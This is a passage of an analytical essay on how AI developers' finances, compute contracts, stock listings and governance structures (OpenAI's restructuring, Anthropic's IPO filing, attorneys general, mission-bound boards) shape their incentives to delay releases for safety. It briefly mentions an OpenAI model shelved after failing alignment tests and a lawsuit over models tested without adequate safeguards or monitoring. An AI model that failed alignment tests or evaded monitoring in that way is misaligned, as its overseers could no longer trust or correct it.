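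A condition of this kind changes who profits from releases and who can object to them, which may affect hundreds of later decisions, even though it doesn't apply to any particular release. It also gives executives a deadline they can cite to anyone holding up the change.

SoftBank's threat grew weaker as the deadline approached. It had agreed to invest at a valuation of $300 billion, and by October OpenAI's employees were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion. At the new price, $20 billion of stock bought on the old terms was worth about $33 billion. If SoftBank had refused to pay, it would have given up a gain of about $13 billion, and OpenAI could probably have sold the same stock to someone else for more. Since OpenAI's executives wanted the restructuring anyway, its completion is poor evidence that the condition compelled them to do it.

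### Suppliers that are also owners

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, lend it money, rent it computing power and sell its models. Cloud marketplaces, through which companies such as Amazon sell other firms' software, supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company could put pressure on Anthropic by turning down requests for more capacity, promoting a rival's models to its customers, or ending its support for Anthropic's credit.

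Credit support matters because Anthropic is young and lenders have little evidence of how it would cope with a bad year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Broadcom and Google lower the cost of borrowing by agreeing to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic, or the data centre company Fluidstack, stops paying. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it did not own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025.

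These ties also limit what the suppliers can threaten. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $189 billion in early December, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic 1210亿云承诺 谷歌真实获利远超持股* (2026), a Chinese market report. If Google did something that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, it would lose about $19 billion on its shares and might also have to pay some of Anthropic's rent. But Google also competes with Anthropic, so slowing Anthropic down would help Gemini, and it is hard to say which interest would matter more to Google. Amazon has less reason to want Anthropic slowed down because it has no frontier model as popular as Claude to protect.

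A supplier that owns no stake in an AI company may be able to threaten it more credibly than one that does. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The contract covers capacity at two data centres, according to a SpaceX description quoted by Willison (2026), and SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of them. Musk could take the chips back for Grok, but SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue. Anthropic would then have three months to replace them, probably at a high price.

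None of these suppliers is known to have threatened Anthropic to make it speed up or delay a release. They have little reason to, because the payments they receive are fixed. Google gets the same rent whether Anthropic releases a model in March or April, as long as Anthropic can still pay it.

### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing on 2 November to add its third-quarter results. Commentators had already published estimates of its finances, some of which were quite inaccurate.

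Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Nearly half of the money raised came from one round in May, in which investors put in $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion and counts $630 billion of spending in seven computing contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a total of up to $750 billion for computing. The last column below gives the figures in the amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

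| | Commentators in October | Amended filing |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion, up 45% (Mowshowitz) | $16.96 billion, up 47% |
| Money available | $122 billion (Tully), $131 billion (Mowshowitz) | $146.6 billion on 30 September, including an available credit line |
| Spending commitments | $630 billion (Tully), up to $750 billion (Kahn), about $800 billion (Mowshowitz) | $895.4 billion |

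The revenue estimate was close. The estimates of commitments differ mainly because they cover different contracts. Kahn put purchases of cloud computing alone at at least $475 billion, and Hoffman and colleagues counted $417 billion of future leases. Together these come to $892 billion, almost the amended total. The amended total omits a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

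Anthropic also reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. Without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The larger cause of the loss was $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity reserved years ahead.

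### The revenue the contracts require

A long-term contract for computing power can influence a developer even if nobody makes a threat. The developer agrees to pay a fixed sum for years, usually whether or not it uses the chips, and has to earn the money from customers who have promised much less. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June, just over 1% of what Anthropic has committed to spend.

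Dividing the largest known contracts by their length gives a first idea of the burden.

| Contract | Total | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | ten years to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| SpaceX | nearly $45 billion | three years to May 2029 | $15 billion |
| All commitments | $895.4 billion | about two decades | $45 billion |

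The payments come early, so the average of $45 billion a year understates what Anthropic will owe in the next few years. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, and to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. If we take half of the total as an upper limit and treat costs as paid when Anthropic incurs them, about $378 billion remains for the 39 months from October 2027, or roughly $115 billion a year.

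Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, down from about twice its revenue a year earlier, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). To keep the share at 55%, Anthropic would need $127 billion of revenue in the first twelve months. That would require growth of about 27% a quarter, much slower than in the third quarter but still very fast for a company of its size. From October 2027 it would need about $210 billion a year, three times what it was earning when it filed. Anthropic told investors much the same: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

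If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and stayed at $68 billion a year, the $146.6 billion it had in September would last a little over three years, until about the end of 2029, not counting anything it raised by going public. Computing would cost slightly more than the company's entire revenue in the first year, and $47 billion a year more than its revenue after that. Tully's figure for adjusted profit and Zinner's for computing imply that Anthropic's other costs, leaving out stock pay and accounting charges, were about $11 billion a year.

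Anthropic's contracts do not force it to hurry any one model out in 2026 or 2027. But if a slowdown of a year or two, of the kind Amodei asked for in September, held back revenue as well as capability, Anthropic would approach the most expensive years of its contracts with much less income than it had planned for. Customers might keep adopting existing models during that time, which would help, but a rival that did not slow down could win those customers.

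Anthropic could avoid or offset some of the cost of its commitments. About $213.8 billion of them either allow termination or depend on conditions that have not yet been met, according to AdValorem. Anthropic might also rent spare chips to others if its contracts allow this, and it could charge a good price while computing power is scarce. Renting out chips would work for a company slowing down alone, but if the whole industry slowed down, everyone would have spare chips at once and they would be worth much less.

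Fixed payments also affect how a developer uses chips it already has. Once Anthropic has paid for a data centre, using it for another training run or for safety tests costs little more than leaving it idle, but executives still have to choose between the two.

Anthropic's executives chose to sign these contracts knowing that the company would have to grow to pay for them, while also warning about the danger of moving too fast. One can read this as a sign that they don't really expect to slow down. They would answer that they need the chips to stay at the frontier and influence their rivals. Either way, the contracts Anthropic signed in 2026 may limit its freedom to slow down in 2029 more than any other decision it makes.

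### What changes when a company is listed

A listed company publishes its results every three months, and if they fall short of analysts' forecasts, its share price usually drops. Executives dislike this because their own wealth is in the shares. Much of their employees' pay is in shares too, so a long decline makes it harder to keep good researchers. A lower price also makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new stock.

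Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is 22 times its annualised revenue, a price that makes sense only if investors expect years of rapid growth. News that changes their expectations can therefore change the company's value by far more than the sales involved. On 30 November the shares rose by almost 16%, or about $240 billion at the listing valuation. A fall of the same size after a delayed release would far exceed the $0.7 billion of growth that the delay itself might cost.

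Shareholders in a listed company can normally threaten to sell, sue, or vote out the directors. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust control the votes, so other shareholders can't remove the directors. Lawsuits over how directors balance profit against the public benefit are also unlikely to succeed. Shareholders can still sell, which hurts the company most when it needs new capital. Anthropic has enough money for more than two years of computing payments, so it can tolerate a low share price for a while, though its employees may be less patient.

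Listing its shares can also make a company's safety commitments harder to break. American securities law lets investors sue a company that misled them in the documents it used to sell its shares. If a company described a safeguard to investors and its share price later fell because it had dropped that safeguard, they would have some basis for a lawsuit. In its amended filing, for example, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI having dramatically accelerated its progress. Meeting that threshold would bring extra safety rules into force. Outsiders can now check whether Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold and applies the rules.

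The same law encourages companies to say less. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic warned its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". An executive who has read that warning may hesitate to write a candid essay about those risks.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit and safety

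Anthropic set out its duties as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned, in the risk section, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who bought the shares had been told that the directors might give up some profit.

Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk in the filing, and concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, Anthropic would let in outside evaluators as promised, but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also found that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. Investors in Anthropic are therefore funding the automation of AI research, which Gan's race model treats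 as the start of the most dangerous period.

About 30% of the filing's 240,000 words concern risks, but Chakravorti complains that the filing presents them mostly as possible losses to Anthropic and its shareholders, with little on the harm the company's products might do to everyone else. Securities law requires this emphasis, so the emphasis is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives care about.

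The wording is also weak evidence because a company has a legal motive to warn investors about anything that could disappoint them, including its own generosity, and a commercial motive to reassure them that this won't happen often. A company with these motives would write roughly the same filing whether or not its founders were willing to make large sacrifices. The filing does show that investors were warned, so they cannot later claim otherwise.

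### Why OpenAI stayed private

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. On 11 September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing "everything happening with safety", and said OpenAI felt no pressure to list. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation. According to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Altman added that OpenAI had put up with a complicated structure so that it could make "decisions that are not obviously in the interest of our business".

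The rival explanation is that OpenAI did not need to raise money from the public. It had announced $122 billion of private funding in March, and Anthropic's $65 billion round in May showed that private investors would still provide sums that companies once had to go public to raise. A company that can raise money privately doesn't have to publish quarterly results, and can wait for a better price before going public.

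The timing favours market conditions over safety as the explanation for OpenAI's original decision to delay its listing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) records that when OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, it said a listing "may be a while". Later that month, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. According to Ma, a leading consideration was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled, and markets were also volatile. OpenAI may also have worried about safety in June, but most of the events Altman pointed to came later, including the Hugging Face breach in July and the public alarm of September.

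His explanation is still a plausible reason for not changing course. In the same month OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its alignment tests, which would have been awkward to do while persuading investors to buy shares. But Anthropic faced the same alarm, listed two months later and sold its shares above the expected price range, which suggests that OpenAI could have done both.

If market conditions kept OpenAI from listing, Anthropic's success removed that obstacle, and OpenAI should list early in 2027. If safety concerns kept it from listing, it should stay private even if investors are eager to buy. It should list only after something about safety has changed, such as companies and governments reaching the agreement that Altman said was needed. A listing in early 2027 without such a change would be evidence against his explanation.

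### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied whether money troubles make companies less safe in industries with much better records of accidents than AI has.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) with its later accidents, so that a fall in profits caused by a crash would not be mistaken for the crash's cause. Airlines with lower margins went on to have higher rates of both accidents and less serious incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. The study was observational, so poor management might explain some of the link by causing both losses and accidents.

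In nuclear power, however, a stronger profit incentive does not seem to have reduced safety. From the late 1990s, as American states deregulated electricity, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. Most of the sellers were also private companies, but regulators had set their prices to cover their costs. The new owners sold power at market prices and kept the profit. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. It found no sign that safety had worsened, and on several measures safety had improved. The reactors also ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2012) estimated that deregulation and consolidation improved operating performance by about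 10%.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched injury records that American workplaces reported to the federal safety regulator with the earnings of the listed companies that owned them. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher in years when a company met or just beat analysts' earnings forecast than in years when it missed the forecast or beat it easily. About one worker in 24 was hurt in the first kind of year, compared with one in 27 in the second. Companies that only just reached the forecast had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, a category that includes training and maintenance. The pattern was weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums responded more to injuries.

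If pressure to meet earnings forecasts causes injuries, taking a company off the stock market should reduce them. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) tested this in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, using confidential injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They compared workplaces at companies bought by private-equity firms with similar workplaces at other companies. After buyouts of listed companies, annual injury rates fell by between 0.74 and 1.00 percentage points, or about 11% to 15% of the earlier average, and stayed lower. They found no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. This fits the idea that leaving public markets reduced injuries, though it surprised people who expect private-equity owners to cut every cost they can. Buyers choose their targets, so they may have picked companies that were about to improve.

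Private-equity ownership can harm safety. In a 2024 study of American nursing homes, Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta estimated that private-equity ownership raised patients' mortality by 11%.

### Why the results differ, and what applies to AI

The studies fit together better than their signs suggest. Suppose a company can save k today by cutting a precaution, which raises the chance of an accident by Δq. The accident would cost the company L. Let m be what a dollar today is worth to it, which is 1 if it has plenty of cash and more if it is short of money or about to miss a target. The company gains by cutting the precaution if

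m × k > Δq × L.

A struggling airline and a company about to miss its forecast both have a high m, so they cut more. A buyout that removes the forecast lowers m. The sale of a reactor raised L, because an owner that sells electricity at market prices loses a lot of money each day the reactor is shut, and a federal inspector can shut it. L is low in a nursing home because families find it hard to judge the care and residents cannot easily move, so an owner that cuts nursing staff keeps most of its income.

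For Anthropic in late 2026, m was close to 1. L was very large, since a disaster that destroyed the company would cost its shareholders $1.5 trillion. If a month of testing costs $0.7 billion, shareholders who care only about money should want it whenever it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than about one in 2,100. So although the high valuation tempts executives to hurry, it also gives them a strong reason to prevent a disaster.

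That result is sensitive to competition. If a month's delay let a rival take customers worth 5% of Anthropic's value, k would be $75 billion, and the testing would have to lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points to be worth it. No plausible shortage of cash would change the calculation as much. The position of rivals should therefore predict delays better than finances do for a developer with Anthropic's reserves. If a developer is short of money and level with its rivals, both its finances and the competition discourage delay.

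The company's loss from a disaster, L, is also limited. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's whole value, however many people are harmed, so even a patient and well-funded company will take more risk than the public would want. If executives expect a rival to cause the disaster anyway, their own caution protects even less of that value, as the race models showed.

The evidence carries over to AI more easily for frequent harms than for catastrophic ones. The four main studies mostly measure harms that are frequent enough to count, such as injuries and unplanned shutdowns. Hausman could not test whether the sales had changed the chance of a meltdown, because there were no meltdowns to compare. The closest equivalents in AI to the harms the studies measure are leaks, outages and models that do damage while carrying out ordinary tasks. Customers notice these problems, so profit may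 well encourage developers to prevent them, as it encouraged safety at the reactors. For catastrophic risks, there is no past record, no inspector has the power to shut a developer down on the spot, and investors can see much less.

The workplace studies are probably the best guide to how a stock market listing will affect AI companies, because they involve the same quarterly targets and the same temptation to make cuts that outsiders won't notice. They suggest watching companies more closely when they are near analysts' forecasts than when they are doing badly. If Anthropic behaves like the companies in Caskey and Ozel's sample, it will shorten testing or bring releases forward in quarters when it is about to fall slightly short. Release dates unrelated to the end of the quarter or to analysts' forecasts would be evidence against this prediction.

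A second indicator, for the slower pressure from Anthropic's contracts, is the ratio of its available money to what it must pay for its commitments over the next twelve months. In September 2026 that ratio was 2.1. If it falls below one while revenue growth is slowing, Anthropic will need new capital from people who can see that it has little choice, and its investors' threats will influence it much more than they do now.

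## How OpenAI went from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has restructured twice, in 2019 and in 2025, and both times it said it could not raise enough money in its existing form. If a developer's need for capital determines who controls it, each restructuring should have moved control from the nonprofit to the investors.

### From donations to capped profits

In 2015, OpenAI's founders thought that progress would depend more on good ideas than on large computers. They set up a nonprofit research lab with no products or investors. Its stated goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of them from Elon Musk. Microsoft and Google each gave at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts.

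By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, more than 70 times what donors had given in cash. Investors wanted a return, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell them. OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes but capped investors' returns. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

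In 2019, the nonprofit gave up a share of future profits to raise capital but kept control. Its board governed the subsidiary, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests might conflict. Investors accepted these terms and put in over $100 million in the first round, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion.

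Later investors each negotiated their own cap. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would have lost control of the company but received shares that made it much richer, and it would have done charitable work in health care, education and science.

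The existing structure bothered investors because it capped their returns and did not let the board directly consider their interests. They became more worried about the second problem after the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023.

State attorneys general can take a charity's directors to court. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say over it. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to analyse the deal. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta of California. Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER* urged both officials to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose.

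On 5 May OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would keep control of the company. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described a more active role for the two officials, crediting their "engagement and prompting". OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman explained that they had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many AGI companies.

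The investors' reaction is some of the best evidence of what they required. SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. In October SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. It was willing to invest even though a nonprofit would still choose OpenAI's directors, as long as it got ordinary shares.

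### What the nonprofit gave up in October 2025

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to all profits above the caps in exchange for its 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion.

Whether that was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let V be everything the company eventually pays its owners, and C the most that investors and employees could have claimed under the caps. Under the old rules the nonprofit would have received V − C once V exceeded C. Under the new ones it receives 0.26V, if we ignore later share sales. The new terms are better for it when

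0.26V > V − C, or V < 1.35C.

If C were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would be better off under the new terms unless OpenAI paid out more than $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $1.3 trillion under the new terms, compared with $4 trillion under the caps. OpenAI published the cap for its first round of investors but not for later rounds, so outsiders cannot calculate the break-even point. Mowshowitz has called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, a claim that is plausible only if OpenAI does extremely well.

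The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This would make up part of the loss in the most successful cases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The warrant may also encourage the Foundation's directors to favour speed, although its 26% stake already does.

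Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, and it negotiated other terms in addition to its shares. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and extended Microsoft's rights to its models until 2032, including models developed after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft's rights to the models had previously excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The Foundation no longer has that reserved right, though its safety committee can still stop a release.

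### What the attorneys general secured

The California Attorney General's office (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October. The next day, Jennings announced similar commitments as conditions for not objecting. Four of the terms directly affect who decides when money and safety conflict.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public benefit against stockholders' returns. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's charter must require its directors to decide safety and security issues by considering only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a month's delay for testing, a director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count the lost sales against the delay. An OpenAI director may not count them as a loss to stockholders, but could still argue that the company needs the revenue to pursue its mission. OpenAI had used much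 the same argument to justify the entire restructuring.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can require safeguards and halt releases. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over actions related to safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend board meetings and see all the information directors regularly receive.

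The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from special Class N shares, which are separate from its 26% stake. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. It could also give up the Class N shares.

Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders would need 90% of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds. At the original stakes, they couldn't do that without Microsoft's votes. Issuing new shares could dilute the Foundation's stake and make removal easier, though the Foundation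 would still choose the replacement.

The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The office can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

The memorandum fixes neither the Foundation's 26% nor Microsoft's 27%. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

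### Who can enforce the terms

| Term | Who can act | How |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Foundation, attorneys general | Replace the company's directors, or sue |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Foundation, attorneys general | Enforce the contract with the company, or sue if Foundation directors neglect their duties |
| The Foundation appoints directors | Foundation, attorneys general | Refuse consent to a charter change, or challenge one in court |
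| Notice, public reports and regular meetings | Attorneys general | Sue; disputes under California's memorandum go to San Francisco's Superior Court |
| Ownership stakes | Foundation, Microsoft and other holders | Ordinary stockholders' rights |

Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum, so they would have to persuade an attorney general to act. The 21 days' notice does not give Bonta a veto, so if OpenAI went ahead with a change he opposed, he would have to convince a judge to stop it.

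The Foundation can enforce fastest because it can replace the company's directors without going to court, but its directors would mostly be disciplining themselves. When the recapitalisation closed, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The memorandum required one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked in government, to its board and the safety committee. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal, two of eleven directors then did not sit on both boards.

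The same review faults OpenAI for possibly giving the safety committee too few staff, and treats adequate staffing as a requirement of the memorandum. The memorandum gives the committee authority and gives its chair information, but it does not specify staff or a budget. A committee of part-time directors that depends on the company's employees for its facts may rarely find a reason to overrule them, and it could still comply with every term of the memorandum.

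Bonta has shown that he will take OpenAI to court. In November 2026 he sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit followed an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. A suit accusing the Foundation's directors of putting profit before the mission would test the October 2025 terms more directly.

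### Two verdicts on the restructuring

OpenAI's *RESPONSE TO PETITION FOR ATTORNEY GENERAL ACTION* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May, defended the plan mainly as a way for OpenAI to survive. Many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI could not offer them traditional shares, and those who did invest had made their funding conditional on restructuring. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year, and Meta as much as $65 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI. They also said that under the plan the nonprofit would remain in charge and have far more to spend on charity.

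Obsolete questioned the claim about investors because Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. The excess demand suggests that the old structure was not yet preventing OpenAI from raising enough money, though it may still have put some investors off.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. His argument is good for the first investors but weak for later ones, who had lower caps. If someone had invested at a $300 billion valuation with a cap of five times, their gains would have stopped when OpenAI reached about $1.5 trillion, a valuation Anthropic reached when it listed. An investor choosing between the two companies would have had good reason to object to the cap.

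The letter also called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. The petitioners had made that claim on 9 April, when it fairly described OpenAI's published plan. OpenAI changed the plan almost four weeks later.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee, judged the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but substantially better than the December 2024 plan. In its view, the nonprofit used to manage the business and now mostly oversees it. The mission no longer comes first in decisions outside safety and security, such as lobbying, where it may also conflict with profit. The company must adopt the principles in OpenAI's Charter, which include a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. But the coalition doubts that this promise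 is legally binding, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

The coalition thought oversight by the attorneys general might increase in practice, because they now have specific terms to check and regular meetings with executives. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was more critical, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 is a counterexample, although he returned within days.

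OpenAI and the coalition disagree more about what to compare the outcome with than about the facts. OpenAI compares it with falling behind richer rivals, and by that standard almost any structure that raises money serves the mission. The coalition compares it with both the structure OpenAI gave up and the one it first proposed.

### What the jury decided about Musk's suit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. California officials had refused to let him sue on the state's behalf, so he had to rely on his own rights as a donor.

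On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his suit outside the three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

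The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, or whether Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival, as OpenAI argued in its defence. The verdict removed a legal threat to the new structure, but it did not limit what either attorney general could do, and it left the two attorneys general as the most important outside enforcers of the charity's interests.

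### How much of the outcome capital explains

OpenAI's need for capital explains the financial terms well. The company created the for-profit arm when donations fell far short of its computing costs. It dropped the caps on investors' returns when investors offering tens of billions of dollars asked for ordinary shares, though its executives also wanted the restructuring.

In May 2025 Obsolete predicted, largely from these incentives, that OpenAI would remove the caps, that investors would not ask for their money back, and that the nonprofit would receive tens of billions of dollars in compensation. The first two predictions were right. The third was too low, mainly because OpenAI's valuation rose. At that spring's $300 billion valuation, a 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion.

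The need for capital does not explain why the nonprofit kept control of the board. An analyst who had looked only at investors and executives in December 2024 would have expected the nonprofit to lose control, as OpenAI had announced it would. The attorneys general were probably the main reason for the change, but perhaps not the only one. In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. Executives who feared Musk had their own reason to let a friendly nonprofit choose the directors.

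The rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions is stronger evidence of the attorneys general's influence. OpenAI's letter of 15 May still had directors balancing the mission against stockholders' interests, with no exception for safety. The exception appeared in October, after five more months of negotiation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chairman of OpenAI's board, wrote that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of the talks. No investor is known to have asked for the safety exception, and it doesn't protect the company from a takeover.

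Jennings and Bonta had this influence because OpenAI began as a charity. No attorney general could have demanded the same terms from Anthropic, Google or Meta, which did not. The two officials lost much of their bargaining power once they let the restructuring go through, because they can no longer withhold approval. If OpenAI resists them now, they will have to sue.

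## Whether mission-bound boards and trusts can overrule investors

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on mission guardians, who are directors or trustees that investors did not choose. Many legal scholars predict that these guardians will do too little because everyone around them wants the company to grow. Fried and Reiter fear that the guardians may also do too much and damage the mission they exist to protect.

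### Why guardians might do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by letting it pollute. Hart and Zingales assume shareholders care about the pollution only as far as they feel responsible for it. A shareholder might gain $100 by selling, but be willing to give up $10,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were theirs alone. If their shares have a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, they weigh $100 against $10 and sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the polluting plan themselves. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

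Hart and Zingales's remedies all take power away from ordinary shareholders, for example by giving some shares more votes than others or by installing a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted measures of this kind. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. It describes "superstakeholders", who have a large stake in a company's future profits and also supply something essential to it. At an AI company these are mainly researchers paid in equity and the cloud companies that provide computing power. Researchers can still resign even if a charter prevents shareholders from voting out a cautious director.

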